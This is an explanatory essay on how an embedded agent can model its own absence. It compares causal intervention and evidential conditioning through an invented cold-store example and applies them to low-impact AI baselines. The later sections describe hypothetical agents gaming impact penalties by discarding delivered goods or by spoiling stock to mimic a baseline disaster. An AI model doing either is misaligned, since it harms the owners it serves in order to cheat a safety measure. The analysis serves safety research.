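# How an embedded agent can model its own non-existence

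## What does it mean for an agent to model a world without itself?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models. People, robots, and programs running on real hardware are all embedded agents. Such an agent sometimes has reason to ask what the world would be like without it, as people do when they write wills. The designer of an AI system may want it to estimate how much difference its own operation makes, and Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein have based a proposal for low-impact AI on a question of this kind.

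An agent knows that it exists, so to model a world without itself, it has to leave out at least one thing it knows to be true. Different choices about what to leave out lead to different worlds, and the phrase "a world without me" doesn't specify which choice the agent should make. The agent can remove its own startup from a causal model and leave the earlier history unchanged. It can suppose that the startup failed and revise its beliefs about whatever might have caused the failure. Or it can suppose, contrary to mathematical fact, that its own program gives a different result.

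### Embedded and Cartesian agents

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change, and she has no controller. Her action and the state of the brain she decides with are both facts about that environment.

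Agents like Emmy lack well-defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts that resemble the parts of everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Another common name is "Cartesian", after Descartes, who thought that the mind could exist without the body. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies this name to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent.

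The game's code doesn't contain Alexei, so he can model a world without himself by working out what the function returns when nobody presses a button. Emmy's model does contain her, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that it must, because she wants to understand the world and cannot fully separate it from herself. To model a world without herself, she therefore has to remove herself from the model, but nothing in it marks where she ends.

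This step is easy to underrate because people who write about decision problems usually take it before they begin. They describe a situation and then ask how different agents would fare in it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can swap agents in and out like this has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the work. They are writing about how an agent compares its possible actions. Modeling the agent's absence seems to add a further problem, since somebody has to specify what fills the hole. It could be an idle machine, a bare patch of floor, or the rival product the owner would have bought instead.

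*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a formal model of Emmy's position. In this model, the environment is a computation that also simulates the agent, carrying out each step of the agent's algorithm by changing its own state. The agent is a pattern in the environment's states, not a separate component that someone could unplug. Deleting the agent means editing those states, which could be done in many ways.

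An agent's record of its own actions and observations is of limited help in choosing among the edits. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of the environment (which observations follow which actions), a model of the agent (which actions follow which observations) and a model of the joint process that the two produce together. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. The agent never holds the bit for more than two steps before resetting it. A model with finitely many states can predict everything this agent and environment will do together, but predicting what would happen under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because longer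 and longer runs of holding keep producing new degrees of belief about the bit.

So an agent that had learned only the joint process could predict its own future as well as anyone could, but would have no basis for predicting what would happen after thirty holds in a row. Its own absence is even further from anything in its past experience. To model that absence, the agent needs to know how the world works (which events cause which, and which machines compute what), and it can't get this from a summary of past experience alone.

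Other agents make it harder for an agent to remove itself from its model of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the word "universe" for an agent together with its environment. They want agents to model universes partly because the other agents in a universe form beliefs about the agent and try to predict its behaviour. Removing Emmy's body does not remove the predictions her neighbours have already made about her, or what they did because of those predictions.

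### Three things that "I do not exist" can mean

For an agent that is a program running on a machine, "I do not exist" might mean that this machine never started, which is a claim about an ordinary physical event. The activation event, X, is the event that switches the agent on, such as the arrival of a signal along a wire, and not-X is its failure to occur. The never-activated world is the world as it would be if X had not occurred, or as it probably is if X did not occur. It may still contain other machines that run the same program.

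A stronger claim is that nothing in the world runs this program. A computation is instantiated when something physical carries it out, so that the world depends on its result. A backup copy instantiates the program, and so does a rival's simulation of it or a person working through the code with a pencil. The claim is still about physical facts, but it is much harder for an agent to check, because the agent can look up its own start signal in a log but has no log of every computer in the world. The claim is also vague in borderline cases, because it is unclear how closely a simulation must match the program to count as running it.

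The remaining possibility concerns the program itself as a mathematical object. A program is a finite list of instructions with a fixed result on each input, and nobody can delete it any more than they can delete the number 17. But one can try to suppose that it returns nothing, or something other than what it does return. A commenter under Rob Bensinger's post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014) compares decisions to Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem lets us predict that no physical computer searching for such numbers will ever find them. It is not located in any of those computers, and would still hold if they were all destroyed. The commenter regards decisions as facts of the same kind, about what some decision algorithm outputs. If such a fact were different, every machine that runs the algorithm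 would behave differently.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a machine can fail to start while someone else simulates its program elsewhere. A program that never runs still has a definite result on each input, just as a multiplication has an answer before anyone works it out.

### Conditioning, intervening and supposing the impossible

Each way of removing the agent relies on a different kind of "if". The most familiar is conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the share of the A-cases that are also B-cases:

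P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Evidential conditioning on the agent's absence, written P(. | not-X), means supposing that the activation event failed and updating on everything that failure is evidence for, including its likely causes. The same method applies to a barometer. Suppose it reads low on 20 of 100 days, and a storm follows on 16 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. The probability of a storm given a low reading is then 16/20, or 0.8.

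The formula for conditional probability is undefined when P(A) is zero, because it then divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant raise this as a difficulty for an agent that knows what it will do and tries to condition on doing something else. An agent that is certain it is running has the same difficulty conditioning on not-X. It has to condition from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know whether the signal arrived.

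Causal intervention also needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the barometer's graph, arrows run from air pressure to both the reading and the storm, with none between the reading and the storm. Judea Pearl's do-operator represents setting a variable by hand. To apply it, one deletes the arrows that run into the variable, fixes its value, and works out the effects along the remaining arrows. If someone pushes the needle down, the air pressure doesn't change, so the probability of a storm stays at the ordinary rate of 20 days in 100. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is therefore 0.2, whereas P(storm | reading = low) is 0.8. For an agent, do(X=0) means holding the start signal off by hand while leaving its causes untouched.

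Neither procedure covers suppositions that could not be true. A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is called a counterpossible. When a shop till charges for eight items at seven pounds each, most people would accept the remark "if 7 × 8 were 54, the till would have charged two pounds less", but would reject it if "two pounds less" were changed to "a million pounds more". This difference is hard to capture in a formal theory. Ordinary probability theory gives "7 × 8 = 54" a probability of zero, so conditioning on it fails, and a normal causal graph has no arrow into a fact of arithmetic to cut. On the standard philosophical account, such a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. There are no possible worlds where 7 × 8 is 54, so both remarks are trivially true.

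A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about a mathematical or computational fact, used to ask what would depend on that fact. One example is supposing that one's own program returns something other than what it does return. Demski and Garrabrant think the need for such suppositions rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. Their five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons its way to taking the smaller of two banknotes, is the standard example of how these suppositions can go wrong.

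### Why the supposition does not refute itself

One might object that it is incoherent for an agent to model a world without itself. Descartes argued that he could not doubt his own existence, because doubting proved that he existed. By the same reasoning, an agent that models a world without itself shows the model to be false by constructing it.

An agent can model a world in which it never runs without contradicting itself. Suppose the agent places orders from a machine that starts when it receives a signal, and it models a world where the signal failed, the machine stayed dark, and nobody placed an order. A contradiction would require the machine to both start and not start in the modeled world, but there it never starts. The agent computes the model in the actual world, so the fact that it is running shows only that the model does not describe the actual world, which the agent already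 knew. Similarly, a will describes a world without its author, who is alive when she signs it.

Modeling a world without oneself seems paradoxical mostly because of the word "I". Ismael and Pollock (2006), in *So You Think You Exist?*, compare the word to the red dot on a public map that marks where the map stands. They borrow a story about Rudolph Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a complete biography of himself without learning that he is its subject. No further third-person detail would have told him. An agent can describe the world in which it was never activated entirely in the third person, as a world in which a machine with a certain serial number never starts. This description doesn't need the word "I", and it is no more contradictory than a map without a red dot. To know which machine to remove, the agent must separately know that it is running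 on the one with that serial number.

Ismael and Pollock go further. They argue that a robot would need a symbol for "I" in order to plan, that it could think "I exist" without the symbol standing for anything, and that the same may be true of people. Many readers will resist that conclusion, but an agent can model its own absence without accepting it. It is enough that a symbol inside a computer differs from the claim it expresses.

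If the agent simply adds not-X to everything it knows, it gets a contradiction, because it knows that the signal arrived. It has to set aside that fact and whatever it believes only because of it, just as someone asking what would have happened if the bus had been late must stop assuming that it came on time. How much else the agent should set aside is an open question.

In some cases, the holder of a model and the model's content also interfere with each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road whose builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No accurate map is then possible, because the map is part of the territory and changes it. In a world where the agent is never activated, its own model has no effects, so this loop tends not to arise, although someone else's simulation of the agent could bring it back. Distinguishing a model from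 the machine that holds it does not help with the supposition that the program returns a different result. The program's text determines its result, so the contradiction is in the content of the supposition.

### The running example

In this invented example, a cold store uses a program to order goods. The machine that runs the program starts when a signal reaches it along a wire, so the signal's arrival is the activation event X.

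- The local power grid is bad with probability 0.001, and otherwise good.
- The start signal fails with probability 0.5 if the grid is bad, and with probability 0.0001 if it is good.
- A bad grid also causes a blackout, which spoils all the stock in the store.
- Last week a forecaster simulated the agent's program, saw that it would order goods, and stocked 40 crates.
- If the agent is switched on, it adds 60 crates.

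The forecaster stocked the 40 crates because of what the simulation showed, and she would have stocked none if it had shown the program ordering nothing. Her work last week had nothing to do with the state of the grid. The example does not specify what she would have done without a simulation.

In a causal graph of the store, arrows run from the grid to both the start signal and the blackout, much as air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm. Another arrow runs from the signal to the agent's order. The forecaster's 40 crates were in place before anyone sent the signal, yet they depend on the same program as the 60 that the agent would add. People disagree about whether a graph may include a node for the program's result, with arrows from it to both deliveries, because that result is a mathematical fact and not an event.

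The agent has to give the expected number of unspoiled crates in the store if the agent weren't there, which is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

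## What does the agent get if it cuts its activation out of a causal model?

If the agent intervenes in the causal model to set its start signal to off, it should expect 39.96 unspoiled crates in the cold store. That is the forecaster's 40 crates, less 0.04 for the one-in-a-thousand chance that a blackout spoils them. Most of the difficulty lies in the causal graph, which somebody has to supply before the agent can calculate this.

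### Surgery on the crate example

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Let G be 1 if the grid is bad and 0 if it is good, and let B be 1 if there is a blackout. A is the number of crates the agent adds, and N is the number of unspoiled crates in the store. The signal X is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it fails. The equations for the store are:

- G = 1 with probability 0.001, and otherwise G = 0
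- X = 0 with probability 0.5 if G = 1, and with probability 0.0001 if G = 0; otherwise X = 1
- B = G
- A = 60X
- N = (40 + A)(1 − B)

The forecaster's 40 crates appear as a constant because they don't depend on the signal. The probability of a complete history is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(g, x, b, a, n) = P(g) · P(x | g) · P(b | g) · P(a | x) · P(n | a, b)

To apply do(X=0), the agent deletes the equation for X, writes X = 0 in its place and leaves the other equations alone. In the product, this means dropping the factor P(x | g) and putting 0 wherever x appears in the remaining factors:

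P(g, b, a, n | do(X=0)) = P(g) · P(b | g) · P(a | X=0) · P(n | a, b)

This is called truncated factorisation, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) use it to define the do-operator in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Only two histories now have nonzero probability. With probability 0.999, the grid is good, the agent orders nothing and 40 crates survive. With probability 0.001, the grid is bad and none survive. The expected number of surviving crates is 0.999 × 40 + 0.001 × 0 = 39.96.

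The same procedure with do(X=1) gives 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 crates, so on average switching the agent on adds 59.94 unspoiled crates.

The factor the agent dropped was the only one that made a dead signal evidence of a bad grid. Without it, the grid in the model is as reliable as on any other day. The equations for A and N already determine what follows from X = 0, so the procedure would work even for a signal that could never fail. Conditioning on X = 0 would not work in that case, because the failure would have zero probability.

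The agent knows that the signal arrived, which is mild evidence that the grid is good. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a bad grid from 0.001 to about 0.0005. An agent that makes this update before it cuts gets a figure of about 39.98 crates. This is a better estimate of what would have happened on this particular day than 39.96, which applies to a day the agent knows nothing about yet. But 39.96 is the right figure to compare with conditioning, because an agent that conditions on a failed signal also has to set aside its knowledge that the signal arrived.

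### Which event should the agent cut?

The agent's presence in the store depends on many events besides the signal, and it could cut any of them.

| What the agent cuts | What else changes | Expected unspoiled crates |
|---|---|---|
| The start signal | Nothing upstream of the machine | 39.96 |
| The power grid, by setting it to bad | A blackout spoils all the stock | 0 |
| The installation of the program, a month ago | Perhaps the forecast, and whatever the owner uses instead | Anywhere from 0 to 99.9 |
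| The decision to build the program | All of this, and what the builders did with their time | The model gives no answer |

Setting the grid to bad is a poor way to remove the agent anyway, because the signal still gets through half the time. Unplugging the machine gives 39.96 crates again. But the signal still arrives in that world, which would matter if anything else in the store responded to it.

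The example doesn't say what the forecaster does if the installation is cut and she has no program to simulate. If she would have stocked 40 crates anyway, the result is 39.96. If she would have stocked none, it is 0. If she would have stocked 40 and the owner would have hired a clerk who orders 60, it is 99.9, the same as if the agent had been there. The agent needs to add these people to its graph before it can calculate the result.

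Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no definite meaning, because dieting and exercise could bring someone to the same body mass index with different chances of dying. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x without directly changing anything else, regardless of how anyone would bring it about. Someone who cares about the method can define a separate quantity for each one.

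Pearl's reply works well for the start signal. Once the agent has chosen X as the variable, it doesn't matter whether a mouse chewed the wire or a technician disconnected it. But the reply doesn't help the agent choose X, and "I was not there" doesn't pick out one particular variable. That statement is closer to an instruction to paint a wall red or blue, which Pearl discusses in the same paper. Such partly specified actions give a range of values unless the modeler adds assumptions.

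Which event the agent should cut depends on who is asking and why. Cutting the latest event whose removal would keep the agent from running changes the least history. In the store, that event is the signal or something very close to it. But an owner who wants to know whether buying the system was worthwhile needs an earlier cut, because she needs a world in which she spent the money on something else and the program was never installed.

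### If the engineers restart the machine

Suppose that when the machine stays off, the engineers notice and, with probability 0.9, send a second signal the same day. The agent then starts and adds its usual 60 crates. Cutting the first signal doesn't change how the engineers respond, so the expected number of unspoiled crates becomes 0.999 × (40 + 0.9 × 60), or about 93.9. This figure is correct for what would happen if the first signal failed, but it is useless as a description of the store without the agent, because it includes nine tenths of the agent's order.

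The agent could also hold every later start at zero, with do(X₁=0, X₂=0, X₃=0, …). Each intervention removes one more factor from the product. Everitt and colleagues define a repeated intervention of this kind for an agent's actions, fixing each one from the present until the end of the agent's lifetime. They also prove that fixing the later actions does not change what a causal agent predicts it will observe next. By the same reasoning, holding the second start at zero cannot change anything that happens before the second signal. If the engineers give up after a few attempts, the answer returns to 39.96.

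They may keep pressing the start button on a machine that has no fault but never starts, because their equations are still in the model. After an hour they might phone the supplier and order the 60 crates themselves, which changes the answer to 99.9. Or they might move the program to another machine whose start signal wasn't on the agent's list. To cover such cases, the agent would have to list every future start on every machine that might host it. The longer the modeled period, the more the result depends on how people respond to a strange breakdown, which isn't what the model was meant to find out.

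The agent could instead cut the engineers' decision to restart the machine. This avoids the mysterious breakdown but changes what the engineers do. Where its purpose allows, the agent can change less by asking only about the stock at a time before anyone could have restarted the machine.

### Finding the variable to cut

Everitt and colleagues point out that the do-operator is defined only for probability distributions that come with a causal graph. A Cartesian agent meets this requirement easily, because its designer has already marked where its actions enter the environment. An embedded agent has no graph with a node marked "me", so it must work out which machine it is running on, which event started that machine, and what else that event affects.

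The agent can get any of these wrong. Suppose the wire that carries the start signal also switches on the store's refrigeration, and the agent doesn't know this. It will calculate 39.96 crates for the never-activated world, but without the signal the store would have been warm and the stock would have rotted. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation, because every step is valid for the graph it used.

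The agent's own experience is a bad source of corrections, because its log covers only days on which it started and so includes no day with X = 0. The store's records include the other days, but they would show only that dead signals and spoiled stock tend to occur together. A bad grid could cause both, or the dead signal could cause the spoilage. Both graphs fit the records, but they predict very different results when the agent cuts X. To tell which is right, the agent needs something more, such as a wiring diagram or an experiment.

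### Causal and evidential value for an agent inside its environment

Everitt and colleagues work out how an agent plans when its environment contains facts about the agent. Their agent repeatedly acts and then receives a percept (whatever it observes), and each percept has a utility. A hidden state s may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's model, μ, therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's own future actions as well as to everything else.

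Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and e for the next percept. The causal value of taking a is

V_cau(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V_cau(h, a, e)]

where the last term is the value of continuing after e under the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The action-evidential value has the same form, with μ(e | h, a) in place of μ(e | h, do(a)). A further version, the policy-evidential value, also treats the whole policy that the agent will follow from then on as evidence.

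Expanding the predictions over the hidden state shows where the causal and action-evidential values part:

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

Both use the same account of how hidden states and actions produce percepts, and differ only in whether the upcoming action counts as evidence about s. Starting up isn't an action the agent chooses, but the same algebra applies to the crates, with the grid as the hidden state. The causal calculation keeps the probability of a bad grid at 0.001, while conditioning on not-X raises it. Even the causal agent treats past actions as evidence, since they are part of h, and a similar step raised the figure from 39.96 crates to 39.98.

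Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. When deciding whether to pet a kitten, a causal agent pets it, because petting doesn't cause the infection. Evidential agents refrain, because petting would be a sign that they already have the parasite. In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The causal agent and the action-evidential agent both see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and stays at home. Everitt and colleagues think the causal agent does best here.

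The causal agent does worse in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. The agent takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty. It would pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both, but only if it could sign before the predictor made its prediction. Timing matters in the same way for the forecaster's crates. A cut at the start signal, after her simulation, leaves her 40 crates in place, but a cut at the installation, before the simulation, might remove them.

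Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer for an agent inside its environment. Meulemans and colleagues chose the action-evidential version for their embedded agents. In the causal alternative they describe, an agent revises its beliefs about its universe in response to percepts but never to its own actions.

The 2015 paper's most troubling result for modeling one's absence is that any model can be converted into one that has a single hidden state and assigns the same probabilities to every sequence of actions and percepts. The evidential agents behave identically in both models, but the causal agent does not. With only one possible hidden state, it has nothing to hold fixed, so it makes the same choices as the action-evidential agent. If a modeler leaves the grid out of the store's graph and treats the spoilage that accompanies dead signals as a chance event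 following the signal, cutting X gives the same answer as conditioning. The figure of 39.96 therefore depends on the modeler's decision to give the grid its own node, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making such decisions.

They also concede that their agents don't fully model the environment as containing themselves. If another machine runs the same program, the two machines' choices are correlated even though neither causes the other, and an ordinary causal graph doesn't represent that correlation.

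### If the past and the laws already fix the signal

In the crate model, whether the signal fails is partly a matter of chance. But if determinism is true, the state of the world last week and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards, including the signal's arrival. It is then impossible for the signal to fail in a world with the same past and the same laws, yet that seems to be what do(X=0) describes.

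Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, describes the problem using a person who didn't blink at a certain moment. It is natural to think that if she had blinked, the distant past would have been the same and the laws of nature would still have been true. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail that she didn't blink, so it follows that if she had blinked, she wouldn't have blinked. Dorr considers several solutions and takes two seriously. One denies that the laws would still have been true, and the other denies that the past would have been exactly the same.

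David Lewis gave up the laws, holding that history would have been exactly the same until shortly before the blink. Then a "small miracle", a local exception to an actual law, would have occurred, probably somewhere in her head. In the store, the exception might be a current that fails to flow in a relay although physics requires it to. Everything upstream stays the same, so Lewis's picture closely matches cutting an arrow in a causal graph.

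Dorr gives up the assumption that the past would have been exactly the same. If the signal had failed, he would say, history would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the failure. Lewis had doubted that such histories exist, because small differences tend to grow quickly into large ones. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, a history that starts close enough to the actual one stays as close as we like for as long as we like, provided that the past is finite. The rapid growth of small differences then helps, because histories that are practically identical until someone spins a roulette wheel can be expected to include one for each number on the wheel, and a relay should be no harder to vary.

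Dorr argues against miracles with the example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. If Lewis is right, putting a glass of water on Frank's lectern, where there was none, would have required an exception to that law. So if someone had brought Frank water, he would have been wrong about the law all along. Dorr finds this absurd, and it also has odd effects on Frank's decisions. Suppose Frank buys ten lottery tickets whenever he leaves the house, expects to do so again, and cares about his career above everything else. He would reason that if he didn't buy the tickets, his life's work would be wrong, and so he would buy them.

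Defenders of miracles might look for an equally absurd consequence of changing the past, and Dorr himself supplies the best candidate. Lavinia has staked her career on the claim that the first million years of history, combined with the laws, rule out a glass on her lectern today. On Dorr's view, if there had been a glass of water there, she would have been wrong. He accepts this because anyone who makes such a strange bet has made her career depend on glasses of water. This consequence seems less absurd to me than the one that follows from allowing miracles.

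Laws of nature are probably simple enough that someone could spend a career defending them, but the facts about the early universe that would rule out a glass of water are far too complicated for anyone to state.

An agent that modeled its absence in Lewis's way would be in Frank's position. It would use its physical theory to predict what happens in the world where it is never activated, and would have to accept that the theory is false in that world. Both views give 39.96 for the crates, because neither a microscopic change in last week's wiring nor a miracle in a relay makes the grid bad or alters the forecast.

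Other absences are harder to produce with a late change to history. Dorr's example is a comet hitting Washington yesterday afternoon. The comet would have had to be off its actual course for weeks or years, so one might suppose that astronomers would have seen it and the city would have emptied. He thinks we can still hold fixed what the astronomers observed, but someone has to choose to do so. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, looks for a theory that requires neither a violated law of nature nor a different past.

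Pearl answers that an intervention is an operation on a model. The modeler replaces one equation, keeps the others, and doesn't have to explain how nature could have produced the result. He compares this to an experiment by "Lady Nature", who can change one quantity directly, without changing the things people would have to change to affect it. Nobody can alter the pressure of a gas without altering its volume, temperature or amount, yet it makes sense to ask how tire pressure affects the ride. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), he adds that the effect of an impossible intervention can set a limit on what future interventions could achieve, constrain the effects of those already available, and serve as a step in calculating them. The agent cannot go back and stop its own start signal, but the figure of 39.96 can still help its owner predict what will happen if she disconnects the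 wire tomorrow.

Cutting its activation out of the model lets the agent do without miracles, as long as the model leaves something out. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (1996), a lecture that became the epilogue to his book *Causality*, Pearl grants that a model of the entire universe has no interventions, and therefore no causality, because nothing outside it can intervene. Scientists rarely model the entire universe, and an embedded agent cannot do so in full detail because it is smaller than its world. It can therefore always cut out its activation, but the result depends partly on where it drew the model's boundary.

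### The never-activated world as a baseline for side effects

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid unnecessary side effects need a baseline world to compare with the actual one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an "initial inaction" baseline, the world in which the agent has never acted, and connects it with an earlier proposal to use the world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. The formal version starts from the agent's initial state and applies a "do nothing" action at every step. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests for side effects in simulated environments, computes the baseline by copying the initial state and running the copy forward. An embedded agent has no copy of the world to run, so it has to rely on a causal model.

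*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) favours this baseline over one that restarts the comparison at every step. If the comparison restarts after a robot opens the front door to leave the house, the robot has no reason to close the door. But the favoured baseline gives the agent a reason to undo whatever it has already done, even where undoing it is harmful. Naiff and Goel call this the offsetting problem. An agent that has delivered 60 crates, and is then penalised for every crate by which the stock differs from 39.96, could reduce the penalty by throwing the 60 crates away.

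## What does it get if it conditions on a rare failure to start?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) also uses the world where the agent is never activated as a baseline, but models it by evidential conditioning on a failed start signal. In the cold store, this gives an expected stock of about 6.7 unspoiled crates, compared with 39.96 under causal intervention. The estimate is lower because a failed start signal usually means a blackout.

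### A signal through unstable gas

Armstrong and Levinstein worry about powerful AI systems with simple goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips might take over the world's industry to make more of them, and it is hard to list in advance every harm it should avoid. They propose subtracting a penalty from the AI's goal instead:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task and has an upper limit, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. To measure R, the AI compares how the world is likely to be if it is running with how the world would likely be if nobody had ever succeeded in turning it on.

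The world where the AI never starts needs a probability above zero, so the AI must have some chance of failing to start. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. The AI starts if X happens and stays off otherwise. P(. | X) and P(. | not-X) are then two ordinary probability distributions over worlds, and the AI has a low impact if they are not too different.

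Armstrong had already used this device in several forum posts. A commenter on one of them, *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), objected that the device only moves the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of the event. Armstrong replied that events seem much easier to define than identity. He acknowledged in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier version of the proposal, that the AI still has to find the event in its model of the world.

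The failure can be as rare as the designers like, because P(blackout | not-X) is the share of failures that come with a blackout, and that share doesn't depend on how many failures there are. P(X) can therefore be almost 1, which Armstrong and Levinstein want because people who have built an AI will want it to start.

### The evidential answer for the crates

In the crate example, the start signal fails with probability

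P(not-X) = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0005999

and the probability of a bad grid, given that it failed, is

P(bad grid | not-X) = 0.0005 / 0.0005999 ≈ 0.833

These figures are easier to follow as counts over 10,000 typical days:

| Grid | Days | Days on which the signal fails | Unspoiled crates on each of those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Good | 9,990 | 1 | 40 |

Five of the six failures come with a blackout. The average stock over the six days is 40/6, or about 6.7 crates.

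This answer would be the same if both kinds of failure were a thousand times rarer. The signal would then fail on about six days in ten million, and five of those six would still have a blackout. The share stays this high because a bad grid makes failure 5,000 times as likely as a good one does, which more than offsets the rarity of bad grids.

If the owner is abroad and hears only that the machine didn't start this morning, she should expect to find about 6.7 unspoiled crates, and she may want to order more. But 6.7 is a poor baseline for measuring what the agent contributes. Given X, the expected stock is 99.95 crates. The difference is about 93.3 crates, but the agent adds only 60. Most of the other 33.3 are the forecaster's crates, which the agent did nothing to save from a blackout.

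Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but they note in a footnote that a counterfactual supposition might work better for someone interested in what X causes rather than what X is evidence for.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

Suppose the wiring in the store is changed so that the signal fails with probability 0.0005999 every day, whatever the state of the grid. The agent then learns nothing about the grid from a dead signal. P(bad grid | not-X) is 0.001, the same as on any other day, and the expected stock is 39.96 crates, exactly what the agent gets by cutting X out of the causal model.

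The two methods differ by a single factor. Intervention weights each state of the grid, g, by its ordinary probability P(g). Conditioning weights it by

P(g | not-X) = P(g) × P(not-X | g) / P(not-X)

In the original example, the extra factor is about 833 for a bad grid and 0.167 for a good one. If the grid has no influence on the signal, the factor is 1 in both cases, and the two calculations become the same.

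In general, conditioning on not-X gives the same answer as intervening when X shares no causes with the rest of the world. A particular question requires less. To predict the stock in the store, it is enough that nothing affects both the signal and the stock by separate routes. The agent must also avoid conditioning on evidence that links the two again. If an alarm sounds whenever the wire or the grid has a fault, an agent that knows the alarm sounded will treat a working grid as evidence of a faulty wire.

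Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities* (2019), gives the example of vitamin D and sun tans, which go together because both come from sunlight. A researcher who assigned vitamin D by coin toss could learn its effect by comparing the two groups, because the coin is unrelated to sunlight. The unstable gas plays the same role as the coin. If only the gas can stop the signal, and nothing that disturbs the gas affects anything else of interest, conditioning gives the causal answer without a causal graph.

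However, adding a gas chamber to the store's existing wiring doesn't remove the other ways the signal can fail. If the gas blocks one signal in a million, nearly all failures still come from the old causes, and an agent that conditions on not having started still gets about 6.7 crates. If the gas blocks one signal in a hundred, it causes most of the failures, and the answer rises to about 38.1. So the answer depends heavily on how rare gas failures are compared with other failures, even though the rarity of not-X itself doesn't matter to the formula. Designers who make the gas very reliable without changing the rest of the wiring make the confusion with the grid worse.

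A better remedy is to define not-X as the gas being in a state that blocks signals, rather than as the agent failing to start for any reason. The agent stays off in every such world, and the state of the gas is independent of the grid, so the answer is 39.96 even if the gas almost never fails. Somebody still has to check this independence, because a heatwave that made the gas unstable might also spoil the stock.

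### Comparing worlds that have nothing in common

The crate example requires only one number, but Armstrong and Levinstein want to compare entire worlds. A fully described world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so for every world w, at least one of P(w | X) and P(w | not-X) is zero. The two distributions therefore don't overlap, even if the AI does nothing.

They deal with this by coarse-graining, which means sorting worlds into cells and treating worlds in the same cell as equivalent. A cell contains all the worlds that agree on a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think millions or billions of such variables may be necessary, so that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The list has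 to leave out anything too closely tied to X. The AI's own electricity use would reveal X, but the whole county's use could go on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

If V_w stands for the list of values in world w, one possible penalty is the largest difference in probability for any cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

Suppose the number of unspoiled crates in the cold store is the only variable. If the agent starts and orders nothing, 40 crates remain with probability 0.9995. Given not-X, that probability is only 0.167, so R is about 0.833 and the agent gets a heavy penalty for doing nothing. It could reduce R to zero by spoiling the stock with a probability of about five in six, which would match the effect of blackouts in the baseline. If start failures were independent of the stock's condition, the penalty for doing nothing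 would be zero, because 40 crates would be equally likely given X or not-X. A low-impact AI therefore needs a start signal that shares no causes with the outcomes being measured, or the penalty may reward it for imitating whatever disaster would have kept it off.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, doesn't work here. For distributions P and Q, it is

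D(P || Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

where the sum runs over all the worlds to which P gives positive probability. If Q gives any of those worlds zero probability, the divergence is infinite. With P(. | not-X) in the place of P and P(. | X) in the place of Q, this happens for every world in the sum.

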